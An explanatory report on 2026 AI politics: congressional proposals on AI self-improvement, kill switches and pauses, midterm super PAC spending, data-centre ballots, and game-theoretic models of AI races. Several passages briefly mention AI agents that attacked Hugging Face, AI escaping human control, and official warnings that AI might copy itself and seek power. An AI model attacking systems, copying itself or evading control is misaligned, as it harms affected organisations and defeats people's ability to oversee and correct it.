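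Two members of the House responded directly to the statement by proposing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides had put online by the start of September. It would direct the government's standards agency to track how much AI is improving AI. Pat Harrigan, its Republican co-sponsor, wanted the government to work out what AI's role in building new AI means while people can still measure that role. Few proposals in Congress address the idea of an intelligence explosion more directly, though this one would only produce measurements.

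### A resignation and a week of proposals

Jacob Coxon quit on 8 September after three years working at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, replied that they really did believe this, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

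Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade may still think everyone will probably survive. So Coxon's "could" did not mean that his colleagues expected to die, but a 10 per cent chance is enough to alarm a legislator.

Members of Congress responded the next day with letters, posts and proposals. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, each wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley told him that a Senate subcommittee was investigating. Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing. Solender counts dozens of members who called for urgent action that week, mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans.

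| Proposal | Who backed it | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI self-improvement | George Whitesides (Democrat), Pat Harrigan (Republican) | An intelligence explosion that nobody notices in time |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | AI smarter than people escaping control |
| Require a "kill switch" | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI systems that misbehave |
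| Test models with government experts | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with encouragement from Ted Cruz (Republican) | AI that helps people make nuclear or biological weapons |
| Create a regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Dangerous AI in general |

A member could back the last three without expecting any kind of takeoff. The kill switch would probably work better on agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face than on a superintelligence that anticipated the shutdown. Lieu told CNN that if people can't turn off rogue AI, they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse". Moran, his co-sponsor, wanted AI to "flourish" and asked for deliberate and prudent lawmaking.

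Not everybody believed Coxon. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, still seems to have taken the danger seriously, since he said on television that week, "This is scary stuff." A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people with extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The Democrat still liked the idea of a special committee on AI because it would spare their own staff from having to learn the subject.

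With four working days left before House members went home to campaign, Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres but nothing on frontier models. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, but none was close to passing.

### Trump and the race with China

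On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one. His more serious argument was about competition with China. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) replays a recording from that month in which he told technology executives, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser." Johnson used the same argument to oppose an emergency session, telling CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

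Trump objects mainly to rules that would compel companies to slow down, and he has supported some other precautions. He had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, and in August his administration introduced a voluntary security review for new models, though eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports doubts in the industry about its force. At the end of September he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives.

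His argument about China can persuade even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, because a dangerous technology may be worse in a rival's hands. Its strength depends on how much a given rule would shorten the American lead. If American companies were six months ahead, a test that delayed each release by three weeks, while the company kept developing its next model, would shorten that lead only slightly. A six-month pause that China ignored would eliminate it. The argument is therefore much stronger against Sanders's pause than against Klobuchar's tests.

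Concern about China can also be a reason to address AI's risks. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the April roundtable that America could lose its edge if Congress did not deal with AI's security risks. On 23 September, Senators Ben Ray Luján and Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump urging him to negotiate standards with Beijing for developing and testing frontier models. The two governments announced a dialogue two days later.

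### Why then?

Coxon's post, the summer's attacks and public worry about AI could each explain why so many members spoke up in September. Public worry can't explain why it happened on 9 September in particular, because about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in February as in late September. But it may well explain why members facing an election in eight weeks thought voters would approve.

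The attacks had been public for weeks without drawing a reaction from Congress like the one to Coxon. The summer break alone doesn't explain the difference, since members were still on break when they responded to him through posts and letters. The timing suggests that Coxon was the immediate trigger. But 1,300 of his peers had signed a warning in July, and it drew little more than a bill about measurement. Coxon was blunter than they were, gave up money to speak, and spoke in the middle of a campaign, but we can't tell from one episode which of these mattered.

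One consultant told reporters that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That may be true of most members, but Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 without setting off a comparable rush. By 2026, legislators could point to real break-ins. MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes a letter of 24 September in which Luján wrote that the recent incidents showed "this is no longer a theoretical concern". The article adds that he thought researchers' predictions deserved serious examination, but told colleagues not to assume that all of them would come true.

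The most likely explanation is that the attacks made the warning believable and the warning gave members a reason to speak that day. Monthly counts of words such as "superintelligence" in parliamentary records would date the rise more precisely than press reports of "dozens" of members, but they couldn't separate the effects of the attacks from those of the warning because the two came too close together.

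### What the new majority plans

Democrats won both chambers in November, and many had already promised to deal with AI in 2027. But House leaders plan to vote first on health care, the war with Iran and tariffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Lieu promised public hearings and "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers". Zoe Lofgren, who expects to chair the House science committee, named quantum technology, fusion and AI as her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

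Most of the investigations that members of Congress have announced concern familiar harms. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Its entries from late November include Nvidia chips that reached China, the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance products, and a Google plan to cut off search for schools that disable AI for their students. Critics who think superintelligence is a distraction could support all three investigations.

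Sanders wants Congress to go much further. On 2 December he called AI a national emergency and promised to work for legislation that "pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence". Under US law the president declares national emergencies, so this was an appeal for urgency with no legal effect. The statement, reproduced by NDTV Profit, begins with jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy, then turns to the future of the human race, which Sanders considers the greater concern. Listing so many dangers gives people who doubt that AI could cause extinction other reasons to join him. But they may not support a bill to ban superintelligence, because a ban would do little about surveillance or screen addiction.

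Several Democrats want Congress to start by creating a special committee on AI. Responsibility for AI is now split among panels on security, energy, labour and commerce. A select committee would bring together members of several of these panels, and a joint committee would include both chambers. Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for a select committee the day after Coxon resigned, and Luján did the same two weeks later. In November John Hickenlooper pressed the idea on Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes a plan that includes a joint committee, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and legal liability for the risks they create.

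In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, ties its proposal for a joint select committee to sudden AI progress. It wants the committee because it regards automated AI research as a significant danger and thinks little time is left to deal with it.

Committee chairs are less keen on the proposed select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders didn't immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", but hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

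In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, where senators heard from technology executives and others. His working group reported the following May and recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and making it safe. Bills on election deepfakes, political advertising and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, arguing that the public never heard the case for acting. They had asked Schumer at the time to open the forums. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away, and both explanations may be right.

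The forums and the report took about eight months. At the same pace, a committee that started work in January 2027 would report in September. That would be quick for Congress, but perhaps too late if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 is right.

Passing a law will be harder than forming a committee. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026) puts the Democrats at 56, including two independents, so they would need four Republicans. Trump may also veto a bill that passes. On election night he posted a picture of a red hat with the word "Veto" on it. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to about 40 Republicans in the House.

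By early December, members of Congress still hadn't agreed on the main contents of a bill, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some Republicans had joined proposals to slow AI down. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits, was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, partly because states had begun passing their own. But three years after the first warnings reached Washington, Congress had discussed catastrophic AI at length without passing a law to govern frontier models.

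### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have also written more rules about existing harms than about sudden progress.

| | Measures that reflect fear of losing control | Measures that reflect other harms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on makers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risk" (law) | Limits on AI in hiring, policing and other sensitive uses (law) |
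| United Kingdom | An international compact on human control of AI (proposed) | Tougher cyber security rules for essential services (bill) |
| China | Official guidance that warns of uncontrollable AI (not binding) | Controls on what AI may say and how companies label its output (binding rules) |

The EU has gone furthest in addressing the fear in law. Most of its AI Act treats AI as a product that might injure people or violate their rights. But the preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The code of practice that Bengio helped to draft lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. These duties apply whether progress is sudden or gradual.

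China's binding rules deal mainly with content. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out material that could undermine the state. A government-backed safety framework published in 2024 warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power over people, but China hasn't based its binding rules on that concern.

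Britain's prime minister now talks about an intelligence explosion more openly than most heads of government. On 30 November Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching systems that could build themselves, "known as recursive self-improvement", and that "humans must always retain control", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thought, while "highly uncertain", that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (quoted in Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns*, 2026). The Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later that it was doubling in under five, which means yearly growth rose from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. This is good evidence that AI is improving faster at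 hacking, but only indirect evidence that it will soon build itself.

Burnham plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and to let independent experts check their work.

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier had prompted the Prime Minister's remarks. He told MPs that the attack was "AI-enabled", but other official statements that day said only that its speed and nature suggested this, according to Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). The bill his government is taking through Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that the recent wave of AI-assisted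 attacks exploits known weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Fixing those weaknesses would help the department even if AI never becomes able to build itself.

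## How did the argument play out in the 2026 US elections?

In May 2025, technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The Israeli news site ynet (2026), summarising a Politico investigation, calls the attempt the turning point that brought the dispute over AI into electoral politics.

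The next month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The backers wanted light regulation and a single federal law that would override state laws. They borrowed their method from the crypto industry, which had built a huge fund to punish candidates who proposed unwelcome rules and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

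Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the rival network, Public First, which wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action. Sledge notes that the company barred the non-profit from spending this money on elections, though a large gift for other work can free other donations for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

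Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, belong to the faction that Gage calls AI Populists, which wants to make the industry's money a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

### How much did they spend?

| Count | What it covers | Industry side | Safety and populist side |
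|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, cited by Gage, to 6 November | Spending for or against candidates reported to the Federal Election Commission | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | The two main networks only | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan, 5 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million for both sides together | |

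The middle row comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which cites Public First itself for the larger number. The last row comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which a count of congressional races would miss. But the side that wanted more regulation spent more in both counts that list the two sides separately. Neither side was among the campaign's biggest spenders. NDTV Profit puts spending by Elon Musk at more than $445 million and by the crypto industry's main super PAC at $166 million.

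### The New York 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Safety-minded super PACs spent $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. About $15 million of that came from Public First, and allied groups presumably supplied the rest. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries all year, and more than two fifths of it went to this race.

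Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Lasher won 39 per cent of the vote and told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Like Bores, he had campaigned on AI safety, and he promised to pursue the same regulation.

Neither side's money clearly decided the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future wanted to defeat an author of an AI law, and he lost, but Lasher also supports regulation. Public First failed to elect its candidate despite outspending its rival by about two to one.

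Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect trouble if they sponsored a law like Bores's. Bores lost, but supporters spent $19 million in his favour while opponents spent $8 million against him, so other legislators could conclude that sponsoring such a law would attract more money in support than in opposition.

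Leading the Future lost some of its own support as a result of the victory. After an outcry from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

By late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge quotes observers who think the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future gave a different reason, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The group said money went further in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their views on AI.

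### From extinction to electricity bills

Many of the donors who wanted stricter rules feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the campaign for those rules focused mostly on other issues. ynet credits the campaign's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children's safety online and, above all, data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. This shift fits the campaigners' own message test, in which jobs and children ranked first and existential risk last.

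Between 2020 and 2024, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres. In the 2026 campaign, 659 did and 387 attacked big technology companies; together they cost more than $103 million. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisement called Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers" because Husted had supported tax breaks for them. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline".

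Brookings also explains why data centres were a better campaign subject than AI itself. Technology companies decide how to release AI, and a town can do little about it, but a data centre needs a local permit, which residents can fight. Residents also blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, so candidates could talk about AI and the cost of living together.

Industry-funded groups often had little reason to discuss AI in their advertisements. NDTV Profit notes that many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had hardly any record on the subject, and an advertisement meant to make a candidate better known can be about anything voters like.

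### Who won in November?

Leading the Future could claim wins for 41 of its 48 candidates, and Public First for 10 of its 17. These win rates are weak evidence of persuasion, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The contested races that Gage lists and her main examples from the other groups are better evidence.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Leading the Future's network in contested seats | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
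| Backed by Public First's network | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost, Ricketts won |
| Targeted by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | Gomez lost | Nine lost |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than their AI policy does. If support for AI safety had won these races, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done well too. But one of them, Scott Singer, lost in Florida's 25th district to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary.

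Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and voters had plenty of reasons besides AI to vote for them. In The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*, 43 per cent of voters said they were voting to oppose Trump and 16 per cent to support him. Three quarters thought the economy was in bad shape. Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats’ stunning midterm blowout* (2026) also cites anger about the war with Iran, petrol prices, corruption and immigration enforcement.

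Press reports credit the populist groups with defeating all 11 of their targets, but both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. Two of the nine, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, were also Leading the Future's losing candidates, so their defeats count as evidence of both its failure and the populists' success.

A group that wants to show its strength will also tend to choose opponents who might lose anyway. If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90 per cent chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39 per cent of the time. A national swing would make that outcome more likely, because it would affect all nine races.

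The swing can't explain the result of the tenth race, in which Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting her and over $1 million against him and Flint. This is the populists' best example, but a single race is limited evidence.

South Carolina's result is harder to interpret. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, and two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, who lost. Brad Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". That position evidently didn't save Graham, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, so her defeat was part of wider Republican losses.

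Kovacevich has argued the opposite, that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data-centre bans did better than those who did (The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026)). This comparison has a similar flaw. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, was running in Texas, where Democrats hadn't held the governorship for decades. She could get a smaller share of the vote than a Democrat in a friendly state and still have run the better campaign. A fairer test would compare how much each candidate improved on the party's previous result, in similar places with and without a campaign against data centres.

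### The data-centre ballots

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the measures ranged from outright bans to limits on energy use and advisory votes, and that different trackers gave different totals.

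These votes are better evidence than the congressional races because people were voting on data centres rather than on Trump or a party. But the places that voted weren't a random sample of the country. Some measures were responses to particular projects, and people have most reason to organise a vote where a project has already made them angry. A resident who dislikes noise would also vote the same way as one who fears superintelligence. Whatever the voters' reasons, AI companies may find it harder to expand if enough towns refuse data centres, although developers may build somewhere else.

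### What does 56 per cent mean?

In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Campaigners have quoted the combined figure of 56 per cent ever since.

But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that AI came last among the factors in the exit polls. About nine in ten voters said that the cost of living was crucial or major. Voters could call as many factors important as they liked, so the 56 per cent for AI overstates its priority. Very few people chose AI when pollsters asked for a single top issue. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll, less than 1 per cent of the electorate said that AI and data centres mattered most to their vote for Congress. In June, 1 per cent had named AI as their top issue in a poll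 by Echelon Insights (2026). The questions differed, but there is no sign that September's warnings made AI the main issue for many people. The Cato Institute favours light regulation and has reason to play down these worries, but the rankings come from independent pollsters.

The exit poll also asked about data centres and AI together, so a yes could mean that either or both mattered to the voter. If data centres mattered to 40 per cent of voters and AI itself to 25 per cent, with 9 per cent caring about both, 56 per cent would say yes. The total would be the same if data centres mattered to 50 per cent and another 6 per cent cared only about AI. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the poll's percentages as answers about data centres alone.

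People who called AI and data centres important were more likely to vote Democratic in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi. That doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, since many would have voted Democratic anyway because of prices or Trump. But even a small effect could decide a close House race, though it couldn't overturn an 18-point lead. In a district with 100,000 voters, 56,000 would call the issue crucial or major. If it led 2 per cent of them to switch from the Republican to the Democrat, 1,120 votes would change sides and the margin would move by 2.2 points.

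Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, even though the Center would benefit if people believed AI had decided the election. They seem to be right. AI probably helped some Democrats, but there is little evidence that it won them Congress.

### Did the campaign divide AI opinion by party?

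Opinion about data centres still cut across party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having one built in their area but mostly voted Republican. An analysis of candidates' online posts, cited by Brookings, found that Republicans were more negative about data centres than Democrats were. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, tightened his policy after his Republican opponent called him too friendly to technology firms. Byron Donalds won the Florida governorship with help from Leading the Future, then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

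Politicians are nonetheless more divided by party than voters are. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress or governor, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). The Republican president supported data centres, and when Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped issuing permits for them, Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Public First had hoped that both parties would take up AI safety, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The new Congress may therefore split over AI along party lines even if the public doesn't.

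Politicians also act on what they believe an election meant. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that the slogan "beat China" hadn't resonated where it needed to. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If enough members of Congress agree with him, they will vote as though AI decided the election, even if it didn't.

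Battiston and colleagues had tried to explain why politicians largely avoided AI in 2024, and none of their three speeches made people more willing to sign a petition about AI. Two years later, candidates were talking about AI in a way that gave voters something to oppose. The advertising counts cover data centres and technology companies, and don't show how many candidates talked about superintelligence. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned extinction in his victory speech, in a line about "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of the danger they are creating.

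## Why might disagreement about a sudden leap hinder coordination?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why rivals who would all like to slow down might fail to do so.

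Disagreement about a sudden leap makes coordination harder because a company that fears one can't count on a rival to show restraint if that rival thinks the danger is imaginary.

### A believer and a doubter

Suppose two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows what a player gets if there is no catastrophe.

| | The other slows | The other races |
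|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 4 |

If either player races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −20. Nobody knows *p*, so each player acts on an estimate.

If the other player slows, racing has an expected payoff of 10 − 30*p*, compared with a guaranteed 6 for slowing, so a player will slow too only if she thinks *p* is above about 0.13. If the other player races, racing has an expected payoff of 4 − 24*p*, compared with −20*p* for slowing, so she will race too unless she thinks catastrophe is certain.

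Now pair a believer in a sudden leap, who puts *p* at 0.30, with a doubter, who puts it at 0.05.

| Average payoff, by the player's own estimate | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 | 6 |
| Race while the other slows | 1 | 8.5 |
| Slow while the other races | −6 | −1 |
| Both race | −3.2 | 2.8 |

Whatever the believer does, the doubter does better by racing. The believer would slow down if the doubter did too, but she can see that the doubter won't, so she also races. Yet the doubter values mutual racing at only 2.8 and mutual slowing at 6. An enforceable agreement to slow down would therefore suit both of them, without anyone having to persuade the doubter that a leap is likely.

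Hope can prevent even an enforceable agreement. Suppose the doubter thinks that competition brings better medicines and cheaper goods, so that the payoff from mutual racing is 8 instead of 4. He then values mutual racing at 6.6 and refuses to agree. The example represents fear with *p* and hope with the payoffs, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to slow down. The believer could still offer the doubter money, technology or access to her markets in return for his consent, since he loses only 0.6 by agreeing and she gains 6.4 even if she accepts his more optimistic payoffs.

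Expecting a sudden leap can encourage racing, because the leap may raise the prize as well as the danger. Suppose racing alone pays 20 because the winner will dominate everyone else. The believer then expects 8 from racing against a player who slows, so she races. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead has roughly this form. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) counters that the assumptions behind such a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race towards it makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to democracy at home more likely. In the example, a believer who accepts this should raise *p* along with the prize, and if *p* rises above 0.35, she would again match a rival's restraint.

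### When players can't tell what their rivals believe

Two believers in a sudden leap can end up racing each other if neither knows that the other is a believer. A believer's payoff from slowing is 6 if her rival also slows and −6 if he races. Her payoff from racing is 1 if he slows and −3.2 if he races. Slowing is therefore the better choice only if she thinks there is at least a 36 per cent chance that he will slow. In an industry full of doubters, each believer may put the chance lower than that and race.

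Fudenberg and Koh study a similar problem over time. Two firms each decide when to stop developing AI permanently, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, and both outcomes are stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh treat the firm that never stops as irrational, but the doubter in the example is rational and behaves the same way.

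Better monitoring has mixed effects in the model. A firm that stops first loses less if its rival notices quickly and follows. But quick detection also gives each firm a reason to keep going until it sees the other stop.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that help developers cooperate. Each has a counterpart in the example:

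- **High trust:** players think it likely that the other will slow.
- **Shared upside:** slowing together pays well.
- **Shared downside:** racing together pays badly.
- **Low exposure:** a player who slows alone doesn't lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a player who races alone doesn't gain much.

They also recommend correcting people who think that developers' interests conflict more than they do. That would help two believers who have misjudged each other, but it would do less for a believer and a doubter who already understand each other well, like the worried and sceptical forecasters who debated for weeks and barely changed their minds. Changing such a pair's incentives may be easier than changing their beliefs, for example by promising a share of any breakthrough to a company that slows down.

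### What models of an AI race add

The example treats the danger of racing as fixed, but developers can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will work safely if it wins. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

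Suppose that ability and risk-taking matter about equally in a race to build AI, and that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If two teams are bitter enemies, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity between them reduces the risk of disaster to zero. With five teams that are bitter enemies, the risk is 80 per cent. Everyone in this model agrees about the risk, so rivalry alone can produce a dangerous race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

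Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk, which rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two enemies learn how capable they are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, seem to find the opposite. In their model, danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and firms find it harder to sustain a careful pace if they can hide their latest models from each other. The difference is that these firms can respond to what they see, whereas Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and cannot change it. Inspections are therefore most useful if they reveal what a rival is doing in time for others to react, and a leap that takes weeks might not leave enough time.

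Most recent models also give both players the same beliefs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does so explicitly. If the expected benefit of getting ahead exceeds the shared cost of a riskier AGI, its two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does. If the cost is larger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate to reach restraint, the better outcome.

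Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A country that sees a 5 per cent chance of AGI each year expects about 20 years of dealings with its rival, while one that sees a 50 per cent chance expects two. A country that expects AGI soon therefore has less reason to fear punishment for cheating, even if that expectation also makes it more afraid of racing.

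*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must seem before a state would pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the formulas imply that a state would match its rival's pause if it thought catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It would pause while its rival raced only if it thought catastrophe about 9 times as bad. The model leaves out disagreement between the states, but we can add it using these thresholds. If one state thinks catastrophe 5 times as bad as winning would be good and the other thinks it only equally bad, the second races, and so does the first, because it would pause only if its rival did.

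Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people see loss of control as a growing danger. They cite open letters, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But Britain and the United States have since renamed their institutes and put more emphasis on competition. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

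Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that even an enormous catastrophe would deter anyone once a race is under way. In the example, if your rival is racing anyway, the catastrophe can strike whether or not you race. Changing its payoff from −20 to −2,000 therefore makes both of your options worse by the same amount and leaves your choice unchanged. But the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if you can secure your rival's restraint by slowing down. So how well fear works as a deterrent depends partly on whether players reach an agreement early enough.

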